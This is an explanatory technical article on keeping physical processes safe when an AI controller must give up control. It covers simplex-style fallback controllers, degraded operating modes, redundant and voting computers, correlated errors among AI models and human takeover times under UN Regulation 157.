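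An ordinary barrier only modifies the AI's commands. Hobbs and colleagues note that it can work without a backup controller, so there may be nothing to take over if the AI has to give up control. The backup version includes a fallback controller and keeps the process in states that controller can handle.

### Giving up performance before giving up control

Graceful degradation allows a longer gap by changing the process before the AI leaves. Driving more slowly, carrying less or attempting an easier task can reduce *a* or *D*. In the slow process, halving *D* adds about 12 minutes to the longest gap, and halving *a* adds 38. An AI that is still working can also lengthen the gap by steering the drift back towards zero. If it leaves when the drift is already halfway to the edge, the longest gap in the slow process is only ten minutes.

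*Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes a series of responses for robots and cars in cities when their safety margin shrinks. They can slow down, leave more distance, choose another path or transfer control to a higher-level safety controller. The proposal has no test results yet, and the trigger for the fallback is hard to verify because a learned model estimates the margin.

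A ladder of degraded modes for the distillation column might look like this. The figures are invented, and the percentages show how far the column has drifted towards the edge of the recoverable set in the current mode.

| Mode | What is in control | Enter when | Return to a higher mode when | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The AI, at full production | – | – | 38 minutes |
| Reduced | The AI, with less liquid entering the column | Drift reaches 30%, or the AI is due to leave | Drift has stayed under 15% for half an hour and no departure is due | 100 minutes |
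| Holding | Simple level and pressure controllers, with nothing entering or leaving the column | Drift reaches 60%, or the AI sends no valid command for ten seconds | Drift has stayed under 15% for an hour and a person has confirmed that the AI works | 4 hours |
| Shut down | Nothing, once the shutdown equipment has acted | Drift reaches 80%, or the simple controllers lose a level reading | A trained crew carries out a planned restart | None needed: safe for ten hours on a winter night |

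These gaps hold if *a* falls from 0.001 to 0.0005 and then to 0.0002 per second, and *U*/*D* rises from 10 in the normal mode to 20 in the modes below it. The operator who lives three hours away would arrive too late in the first two modes. In the holding mode, the operator would arrive in time even if the simple controllers failed as soon as they had steadied the column.

The conditions for moving back up a mode are stricter than those for moving down, because otherwise the column might flip back and forth. Leaving the holding mode also requires a person's approval. Hobbs and colleagues call such a switch "latched", meaning it stays in the fallback until a separate condition releases it. An AI that fails once and then seems to recover may still have the same fault.

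The AI may stop working without warning while the column is in its normal mode, so the simple controllers have to be able to recover from every condition that mode allows. Stepping down to a simpler mode takes time and can upset the process. For instance, cutting the flow into a column changes its levels and temperatures. The step-down therefore has to start well before the column reaches a condition the simple controllers can't recover from.

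Slowing down doesn't always help. According to Stein, the X-29 was slightly unstable at supersonic speeds but highly unstable at subsonic ones, so slowing it down would have left less time to hand over control. The F-16's ground-avoidance system doesn't start its manoeuvre if the aircraft is flying too slowly.

### Switching too late or without need

A proof that the fallback can always recover is only as reliable as the model of the process it is based on. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested this on a wheeled robot that had to stay within one metre of its path, as a delivery robot on a pavement might. Its two fallbacks were versions of a simple path-following program, one faster and the other slower but able to recover from more positions. To imitate a fault, the team reversed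 the main controller's steering.

In an idealised simulation, the monitor only needed to look one control interval ahead, or 0.05 seconds. In 4,000 runs the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. On the real robot the same rule switched far too late, and the robot strayed by up to 11 metres. The model had left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Looking half a second ahead nearly solved the problem, but the robot still broke the limit three times when it could use both fallbacks. With a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds, it stayed within 0.7 metres in every test.

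Reversed steering is a demanding test because a controller that pushes the wrong way uses up the margin faster than having no controller. In the one-line model, if the AI pushes outwards at full strength, the gap falls to (1/*a*) ln(2*U*/(*U* + *D*)), which is 0.3 seconds instead of 1.15 for the fast process. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the common precaution of switching before the edge, with a margin based on how fast the process can change and how long the interval lasts. If the monitor checks every 0.05 seconds and looks only at the current drift, the fallback for the fast process would have to take over at 79% of the way to the edge.

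Switching too early also causes problems. The designers of the F-16's system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, an order that Hobbs and colleagues describe as critical to the system's acceptance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from this that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained. One pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

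The wheeled robot also switched needlessly once, when its navigation software recalculated the route and the path seemed to bend suddenly. The fallback was in control for only one interval. A needless switch does much more harm if it shuts down a plant for a day or stops a car in a live lane.

Looking further ahead reduces late switches but causes more needless ones. Engineers can reduce both by making the fallback able to recover from more conditions, or by proving that it can already recover from more of them. Jäger and colleagues did this by calculating the recoverable set for the bends immediately ahead rather than for every possible bend, and by combining the two fallbacks. In simulation, the main controller could then stray 0.44 metres on average before the switch, compared with 0.39 metres when only the faster fallback was available.

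### A fallback that fails together with the AI

The original Simplex design protects a process only from faults in the complex controller, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out. If the fallback shares sensors, a computer or a power supply with the complex controller, one fault can disable both.

A false reading can make the fallback itself dangerous. If an F-16's navigation unit reported the wrong direction as up, the ground-avoidance system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks the equipment it depends on and does nothing if some of it has failed. Hobbs and colleagues describe checking whether each component still sends a regular signal and whether its readings fall within a plausible range. These checks are common, but a level sensor stuck at a normal value would pass both.

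A fallback can reasonably do nothing when there is a pilot to take over. But if the AI has to hand over control because a sensor has failed, a fallback that does nothing for the same reason leaves the process without a controller. The last fallback should therefore need as few sensor readings as possible, or none at all, as with a spring that closes a valve when the power fails.

Even when cameras and other sensors work, a learned model may misinterpret what they record. For example, a simple braking program that relied on the Cruise robotaxi's software to interpret the scene would also have missed the pedestrian under the car. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the architecture to perception, so that a safety component and a learned one work together to interpret the scene. It recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor, because copies of a learned component can share its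 faults.

The fallback also has to be able to run. Sha says engineers should verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite the faults it is supposed to survive. One of his group's methods is to build the simple controller directly into a separate chip, where an operating system crash can't stop it.

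### Fallbacks for learned controllers

Learned controllers make run-time assurance more attractive because realistic ones cannot yet be fully verified, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes. The paper proposes a Simplex layer to handle whatever testing and verification missed before deployment.

Jäger and colleagues tried such a layer with a neural network that had learned to drive their robot by copying a person. Over three runs on an urban test track, with the monitor looking 0.6 seconds ahead, the robot strayed no more than 0.41 metres. Not counting the start and end of the track, the fallback took over about once per run, for about a second at most. Three runs on one track are thin evidence, and the team found the 0.6 seconds by experiment rather than by proof. But the result does show that a simple program can protect a real robot from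 a neural network's mistakes without taking over most of the driving.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the fallback's output during operation instead of requiring that the fallback itself be verified. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the fallback proposes a complete plan that ends in a safe condition, and a monitor checks it. If the next plan fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed.

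This method could be very useful for an AI that may have to leave suddenly. It doesn't depend on how the plan was made, so the AI could write the plan, update it constantly and leave it with a simple program that only has to carry it out. An aircraft's plan might end with circling at a safe height, which would give a successor until the fuel ran low to take over. But a program following a stored plan can't respond to anything the plan didn't allow for, such as another aircraft entering the circle, so the method works best for short gaps and predictable surroundings.

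Some recent safeguards keep the AI working rather than replace it. *ActFovea* (2026) protects robots that turn camera images and instructions into movements. It detects when the images no longer match the robot's motion, constructs a corrected image and checks the resulting movements before accepting them. The method raised success rates by 7.0 percentage points when the robot's actions drifted and by 9.8 points when its images arrived late. It can make losing the AI less likely, but it doesn't provide a controller to use once the AI is gone.

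### Tasks that no simple controller can do

Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller could meet all the requirements, because the complex one is then unnecessary. So wherever an AI is justified, a simple fallback will do less than the AI does. For example, conventional automation could never run the JSR column at full production. But a fallback doesn't have to make a saleable product. It can keep liquid and vapour circulating inside a closed column, which is much easier.

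Speed alone doesn't make a task too hard for a simple controller. No pilot could have kept the X-29 stable by hand for long, but the aircraft's three digital control channels were backed up by three analogue ones that used very basic control rules. The X-29 was hard to control because its instability grew so fast compared with how quickly its hardware could respond. No controller, however sophisticated, could meet the usual safety margins, and the aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed them. Stein's rule of thumb is that the hardware should be able to respond at least ten times as fast as the instability grows.

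Simple controllers do badly when preventing harm requires judgement about an unfamiliar scene. Conventional software can land an airliner on a suitably equipped runway, but choosing a field for an emergency landing requires recognising power lines, slopes and people. Simple controllers also do badly when dangers conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most critical danger first, so an aircraft might avoid hitting the ground by flying into prohibited airspace. That is usually the right choice, but someone has to rank the dangers in advance.

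It can also be unclear what the monitor should measure. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that systems built on large general-purpose models typically have no certified operating region and no verified fallback with precise switching conditions. If a care robot has lifted a patient halfway out of bed, freezing leaves the patient hanging, and lowering them safely depends on where their arms and legs are. A fallback for that task would have to interpret the scene almost as well as the AI does, which would make it about as hard to verify.

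## Using duplicate computers or a second AI as the successor

If a process can't stop and no simple controller can run it, the successor has to be about as capable as the AI. It could be a second computer running the same program, or a different AI that can do the job. Aircraft designers have relied on duplicates for decades. They work well against a broken circuit or a dead power supply, but help much less when whatever disabled the AI also disables the duplicate.

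### Hot, warm and cold backups

A hot backup receives the same sensor readings as the main controller and continuously works out its own commands, so it can take over almost immediately. A cold backup stays switched off until someone needs it. A warm backup is running but has to catch up on recent events before it can take control.

The grace time determines whether a cold backup is fast enough or a hot one is needed. A cold backup that takes ten minutes to start would be fast enough for the distillation column in its normal mode, where the longest gap is 38 minutes. The balancing robot, with a gap of 0.7 seconds, needs a hot backup. But a hot backup processes every input that the main controller does, so a malformed message that crashes one may crash the other at the same time. A cold backup never receives that message, but it needs regular tests because it may be broken when someone switches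 it on.

### Voting

If two computers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but their outputs alone don't reveal which. Detecting the disagreement is still useful when the process has a safe state. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement turned the signals red. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement between two programs disconnected the control of the slats and flaps on the wings, because the aircraft could fly and land safely without that control.

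A process that has to keep going needs at least three computers, so that two can outvote a faulty one. For a numerical command, the simplest vote is to take the middle value. If three computers command a control surface to move by 4, 5 and 40 degrees, the middle value is 5, while the average is more than 16. If one computer drops out, a disagreement between the remaining two doesn't show which is faulty, so designers add self-tests to help identify it.

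Voting works best when all the computers should give the same answer, but two AIs can give different answers that are both right. For example, when three AIs vote on how to steer a car around an obstacle, one may choose left, another right, and a faulty third straight ahead. Taking the middle value would then send the car into the obstacle. AIs therefore have to vote on whole plans, or one has to control the process while the others only check it.

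### Taking over without a jolt

A controller's next command often depends on what has happened before. Suppose the column's steam valve is 60% open and the measurement it controls is exactly on target. A common type of controller sets the valve to

*u* = *Ke* + *I*,

where *e* is the present error, *K* is a constant and *I* is a running total built up from past errors. With no error, the whole 60% comes from *I*. A backup that started with *I* = 0 would shut the valve at once, although nothing was wrong with the column.

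To prevent this, the backup can keep resetting its total to *I* = *u*ₘ − *Ke*, where *u*ₘ is the main controller's latest command. The backup's first command after the takeover then equals the main controller's last command. The system can also fade from one controller to the other over a second or two. *Retrofit Reconfigurable Control Systems*, a 2005 presentation on flight tests of an F/A-18 fighter, includes a diagram with "fader logic" for moving between two sets of control rules.

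Both methods assume that the main controller's last commands were sensible. If a fault had already driven the valve to 90%, a backup that copied this value would continue the error. After some faults, it is better to discard the old state and accept a jolt.

An AI handing over control may need to pass on information such as its plan, a summary of the last few hours and the instructions it has already sent. An identical copy can load all of this from a saved file. A different model generally can't use the first one's internal numbers, so it needs a record that both can read. The transfer is easier between similar AIs, but they are also more likely to make the same mistakes.

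### An aircraft that needs its computers

The X-29, the unstable aircraft from the previous section, had forward-swept wings. Its designers accepted the instability in return for less drag. Gera (1986), in *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane*, reports that a deviation doubled in 0.14 seconds when the air pressed on the aircraft hardest. That is close to the 0.12 seconds calculated earlier from Stein's figures. At Gera's rate, an uncorrected deviation would in theory grow about 140-fold in one second.

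According to NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft* (2021), the computers sent up to 40 commands a second, which is five or six for every doubling. The three digital computers and their analogue backups took over from one another in this order:

1. If one digital computer failed, the other two carried on.
2. If a second digital computer failed, control passed to the analogue computers.
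3. If one analogue computer failed, the other two carried on.

At step 2, one digital computer might still be working, but there would be no other digital computer to compare it with.

Earls and Sitz (1989) describe the vote in *Initial Flight Qualification and Operational Maintenance of X-29A Flight Software*. The three digital computers exchanged sensor readings so that all of them used the same inputs. They then exchanged commands, and circuits in each unit sent the middle command to the motors that moved the control surfaces. The aim was to bring the aircraft home safely after any two failures.

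All three digital computers ran the same software, so a programming error could have affected them all at once, and a vote would not have detected it. The analogue computers protected against this because they didn't run that software. They also had their own sensors for rotation and air pressure, and they could recover the aircraft from any condition in which it was allowed to fly. *AFTI/F-16 flight test results and lessons*, about another experimental fighter, describes a trade-off between simplicity and capability in backups that differ from the main system. The aircraft also needs full protection while it switches to the backup.

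Each of the X-29's digital computers shared a box with an analogue backup, so a fire in one box could have destroyed both. NASA still estimated that total failure was about as likely as mechanical failure in a conventional control system. The two X-29s survived all 422 research flights, but that record only rules out a loss rate above about 0.7% per flight (with 95% confidence), so the case for the design depends mainly on analysis and on tests of its parts.

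### A spacecraft that can't retreat

When something goes wrong on a spacecraft, its computer usually switches to "safe mode". It stops all but the essential work, turns the solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. While the spacecraft is cruising to its destination, it can stay in safe mode for days or weeks.

For a few hours of a mission, a spacecraft can't deal with a fault by stopping to wait. It has to fire its engine at the right time to enter orbit around a planet, or it will fly past, and it has only minutes to land. Engineers therefore suspend its usual response of stopping to wait during these phases and program it to keep going, on its backup computer if necessary.

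When NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars in August 2012, its descent took about seven minutes, while a radio signal took about 14 minutes to reach Earth. The rover was already on the ground when its controllers heard that it had entered the atmosphere, so no person could have taken over. It carried two identical computers, and the backup ran a simplified version of the landing program during the landing. A computer that takes over halfway down also needs a record of which steps are complete, because releasing a parachute too early would be as bad as not opening it.

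In December 2010 the Japanese probe Akatsuki began an engine burn of about 12 minutes to enter orbit around Venus. A blocked valve upset the fuel supply, the probe turned out of position, and its computer ended the burn after about two and a half minutes. Akatsuki flew past Venus and had to circle the Sun for five years before it could try again with its smaller thrusters, which succeeded. A second computer wouldn't have fixed the valve. Ending the burn may have saved the probe, even though it missed its orbit, but a lander that stops its engines in mid-descent can't try again.

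### How shared causes undo the benefit of a backup

Duplicates are attractive because of a simple multiplication. If each of two controllers fails once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in

1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 demands.

A common-cause failure is one event that disables both the main controller and its backup, such as a power cut, a shared programming error or a false reading from a shared sensor. Let *p* be the chance that one controller fails on a given demand, and *β* the fraction of its failures that come from a cause affecting both. The chance that both fail is then roughly

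*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]².

With *p* = 0.001 and *β* = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.0000008. The two controllers therefore fail together about once in 10,000 demands, 100 times the rate given by the simple multiplication.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both controllers fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 demands |
| 1% | 91,000 demands |
| 10% | 9,900 demands |
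| 50% | 2,000 demands |
| All | 1,000 demands |

A third controller barely helps if the same causes would also disable it, because *βp* stays the same. It is more useful to remove shared causes, for instance by giving the backup its own power supply and sensors. Shared physical causes are easy to overlook. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system.

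### Programs written by different people

Shared programming errors are harder to find than shared power supplies. N-version programming is a proposed defence in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and the output is chosen by vote. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the experimenters ran all 27 on the same million random cases.

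The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some programmers made the same mathematical mistakes, such as forgetting that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities.

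In the published counts, the average program failed about 700 times and the average pair failed together about 13 times, so a program shared roughly 2% of its failures with any one other program. If the programs had failed independently, the average pair would have failed together only 0.4 times.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracies. The original paper covered one problem and short programs, and it cautiously concluded that voting might be less reliable than theory predicted, not that it was useless.

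### Programs written by different AIs

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They produced 69 programs from combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the first 200 tests. In the next million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

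Most of these joint failures came from one geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from competing companies' tools.

Ron and colleagues conclude that voting is still worthwhile, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But most of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program that failed more than 10,000 times. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases. A program picked at random therefore had a 38% chance of containing the shared mistake, and a random group of three had a 31% chance of having it in at least two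 programs, enough to win the vote.

Measured the same way as the students' programs, a program shared about 15% of its failures with any one other program, rather than 2%. If two controllers each fail once in 1,000 demands, sharing 2% of failures would mean they fail together about once in 50,000 demands, and sharing 15% would mean about once in 7,000. These results come from one small programming task, so they show only that different suppliers don't guarantee different mistakes.

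In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models, mostly small or older ones, on a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the possible gain. Changing the model's instructions made almost no difference.

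The programs' failures overlapped even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values. This is worrying because unusual conditions are one reason an AI may have to hand over control.

### Other mistakes that AIs share

Models also make the same mistakes outside code, and a shared mistake can win a vote among them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, did so more than 99% of the time.

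Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models should fail less often, but when one does fail, a second model may help less than its own record suggests.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured how closely the forecasting errors of three companies' models followed each other on 568 questions. The correlations were between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

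None of these experiments involved controlling a machine, where two AIs might have different sensors and training. Operators who want to use a second AI should therefore measure how often both AIs fail in the same situations in their own process, for instance by running both on recordings or simulations of past disturbances. Suppose the main AI mishandles 40 of these disturbances, and the backup mishandles 10 of those 40. The backup then fails in 25% of the cases where it is needed, even if it handles 99.9% of ordinary situations correctly.

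A backup's value also depends on why the main AI has to hand over control. If a circuit has failed, an identical copy on another computer is an excellent successor. If the weather is unlike anything in the AI's training, the copy is no better prepared for it. If the overseers have stopped trusting the AI, they have no reason to trust a copy of it.

### When the AI service disappears

Two AIs that depend on the same company can also fail together for non-technical reasons. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, as Perez explains, so it withdrew both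 models from everyone.

Users had almost no notice. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, which was early on Saturday morning in Japan. Perez cites a report by the news site Axios that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Even if Anthropic had warned its customers immediately, the operator who lives three hours from the distillation column could not have reached it in time. The column would have needed its holding mode, which allows four hours.

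Anthropic apologised for the disruption but didn't describe what happened to particular customers. Customers lost access to the two models, while the company's other models kept working. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. Mythos 5 had gone to a small group that included cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. A backup that could run a process for only a few hours would not have been enough, and nobody could have known on the first evening how long the gap would last.

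A customer with a second provider could have switched to another company's model. Anthropic said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find certain software flaws, the ability that had prompted the order. But those models may not have been able to replace Fable 5 in every task. The switch would have worked only if the customer had already tested the second model, connected it to the equipment and given it permission to act.

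A second provider also doesn't protect against an order that covers both. Perez reports that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 later in June at the government's request. Existing users lost nothing, but the delay shows that one government can put pressure on two competing companies. In its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls might have let Anthropic keep serving some customers, but a plant staffed by foreign nationals would still have lost access to the models.

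The best backup depends on what has failed:

| What fails | Another model from the same provider | A second provider | A model on the plant's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model is withdrawn | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| The provider's whole service stops | No help | Helps, unless both use the same data centre | Helps |
| A government order covers several providers | No help | No help if the order covers both | Can keep running, but using it may be illegal |
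| The plant loses its internet connection | No help | No help | Helps |
| The plant loses power | No help | No help | Helps only with its own power supply |
| The main AI misjudges the situation | May make the same mistake | May make the same mistake | May make the same mistake |

A model on site covers the most cases, but someone has to maintain it, and the plant's computers may be able to run only a weaker one. For the column, a weaker model might be good enough if it only has to keep the liquid levels steady until a skilled operator arrives.

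## Handing control to a person

Even a skilled operator can't take over the column immediately on reaching the control room, because they still lack information and authority. In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) call an inadequate takeover a major hazard of automation in nuclear plants. A takeover can be inadequate because the machine's request comes too late, the person isn't ready or nobody completes the transfer. At the US plant Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, a control rod was not fully switched from automatic to manual operation, and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

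### Seven steps

A careful handover has seven steps, and each needs a plan for what to do if it fails. The table shows these steps for the column, with invented details.

| Step | What happens | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the need early | The AI notices that a snowstorm is pushing the column towards conditions outside its training | An alarm that doesn't depend on the AI starts the handover |
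| 2. Request takeover | The AI sounds an alarm, phones the operator and gives the time available | After three minutes without an answer, the AI calls the next person and reduces production |
| 3. Brief the person | The operator learns the levels, the recent valve changes, the problem and the advised next action | The AI moves the column to its holding mode, which needs less explanation |
| 4. Confirm readiness | The operator repeats the situation back and names the first action to take | The AI keeps control and asks for someone else |
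| 5. Transfer authority | One switch makes the valves obey the operator and ignore the AI, and every screen shows the change | The AI keeps control, or the simple controllers take over if the valves no longer obey it |
| 6. Check that control is adequate | The AI watches the levels for 20 minutes without touching the valves | The AI warns the operator, and the simple controllers take over if the drift reaches 60% |
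| 7. Release | The AI stops once the levels are steady and the operator agrees | The simple controllers and the shutdown equipment remain available |

Until step 5, the AI usually responds to a failure by staying in control and making the column easier to run. This works only if the AI is still working properly. If it has a fault, the simple controllers have to hold the column until the operator takes over.

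Mavridou and colleagues separate requirements for sharing status data from requirements for helping a person decide. A briefing needs to do both, because an operator who sees forty correct readings may still not know which one matters.

Step 6 is easy to leave out. Mascherona and colleagues list stopping monitoring before the takeover has finished as one of a machine's unsafe behaviours. At the column, a mistaken valve change might take many minutes to show up in the levels, so normal levels in the first minute are weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

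If an operator in the building needs three minutes to reach the controls, ten for the briefing and twenty to show that the levels are steady, the takeover time is 33 minutes. In its normal mode, the column can go without control for at most 38 minutes, only five minutes longer, so the AI should keep control for as much of the handover as it can.

### How quickly drivers respond

The most detailed measurements of takeovers come from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all of them in simulators. Each study timed drivers from a request to take over or a visible hazard until they braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

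The review also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 seconds |
| Reading or watching something without holding it | +0.29 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
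| Request by sound instead of only by a visual signal | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound are each based on five or fewer studies. Drivers given more time take longer to resume control, partly because they have time to check their mirrors and adjust their seat. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took almost 20 seconds on average.

A system designed around the average takeover time would give many people too little time. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the averages in their review could hide much slower individuals, and that collisions are outliers. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and likewise found that a minority of drivers need far longer than the rest. In one study they cite, older drivers who had been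 reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds, so a driver two standard deviations slower would have needed about eight seconds. Wang and Zhou (2026) note in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* that Eriksson and Stanton measured times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent.

The reviews also disagree about some causes. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* (Sekadakis and Yannis, 2025) analysed 51 studies and found that drivers took over sooner in heavier traffic and later after urgent requests. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on both points. The type of hazard may matter more than either review could show. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment in which drivers had a conversation, a memory task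 or nothing extra to do before a takeover. These tasks affected the driving less than the type of hazard did. A pedestrian led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than a crashed vehicle.

According to *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of their situation were quicker to look back at the road and switch modes. How soon drivers took conscious control depended mainly on their spare capacity, and those with less took longer. An alarm that makes an operator look up quickly may therefore do little to help if the operator is already overloaded.

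### From the first input to adequate control

Most of these figures measure only the time until the driver's first action. The takeover time *T* in the basic test runs until the successor controls the process adequately, which can be much later.

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, switched off the automation in a simulated car on a motorway and recorded how 37 drivers coped. The drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering, and a car at 70 mph travels more than a kilometre in that time. After the first ten seconds or so, they steered more steadily if the automation had switched off at a predictable time than if it had done so because they were looking away from the road.

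Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers who were supervising driver-assistance systems. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than it had in the five seconds before. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds. A car can therefore remain in danger for several seconds after a person takes control. The drivers didn't necessarily drive badly, because they were often reacting to a danger that was already growing.

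Their equations also provide a way to check whether a driver is braking hard enough. Let *s* be the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed. The time to collision is *s*/*c*, and it starts to rise only when

*b* > *c*²/*s*.

Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another that is moving at a constant speed, and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second. The time to collision is four seconds, and it starts to rise only if the driver brakes at more than 2.5 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes at 1 metre per second squared has already taken over by the usual measure, but will hit the car ahead after about 5.5 seconds unless they brake harder.

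A fast takeover can be a bad sign. In the studies that Sekadakis and Yannis analysed, shorter takeover times went with harsher braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Drivers who react at once may not yet understand the situation, though a more dangerous situation could also cause both the fast reaction and the crash.

Liang and colleagues recommend giving drivers their expected takeover time plus a buffer. In the studies they reviewed, the suggested total was 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that also reported takeover times, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to make their first conscious input, which left a buffer of 6 seconds. If the warning comes much earlier, a driver who sees no problem ahead may treat it as a false alarm.

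### Ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. When the system needs the driver, it has to issue a "transition demand", and the regulation sets out what follows:

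1. At 0 seconds, the system asks the driver to take over. It keeps driving and stops any film on the car's own screens.
2. Within 4 seconds, it makes the request more insistent.
3. After at least 10 seconds without a response, it starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The car turns on its hazard lights and slows down, normally by no more than 4 metres per second squared.
4. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the car can't move again without the driver's input.

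At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs at least another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at no more than 4 m/s². Together that takes at least 19 seconds and about 520 metres. When the system knows in advance that the driver will have to take over, such as at the end of the motorway, the regulation requires it to ask early enough that the car can stop before that point if the driver never responds.

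Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' review and slightly longer than the average allowance of 8.65 seconds implied by Liang and colleagues' figures. It is much shorter than the slowest times that Eriksson and Stanton measured. But a slow driver can still take over while the car is braking, and if the driver never responds, the car stops. Stopping in a live lane can be dangerous, but either the driver or the system controls the car until it stops.

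The regulation offers less protection against a driver who responds quickly but drives badly. When the driver deliberately switches the system off, the design must ensure that they are in control of the steering, for instance by confirming that they are holding the wheel. Holding the wheel doesn't guarantee steady steering, which took the drivers in Merat and colleagues' study about another half a minute. A stricter rule could require the system to keep checking the car's position and time to collision after it hands over, and to help with braking if necessary.

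The system also checks whether the driver is available before it needs them to take over. It must have detected at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Otherwise it warns the driver, and it issues a transition demand within 15 seconds of starting the warning. A driver who blinks normally while reading could pass such a check without knowing what is on the road.

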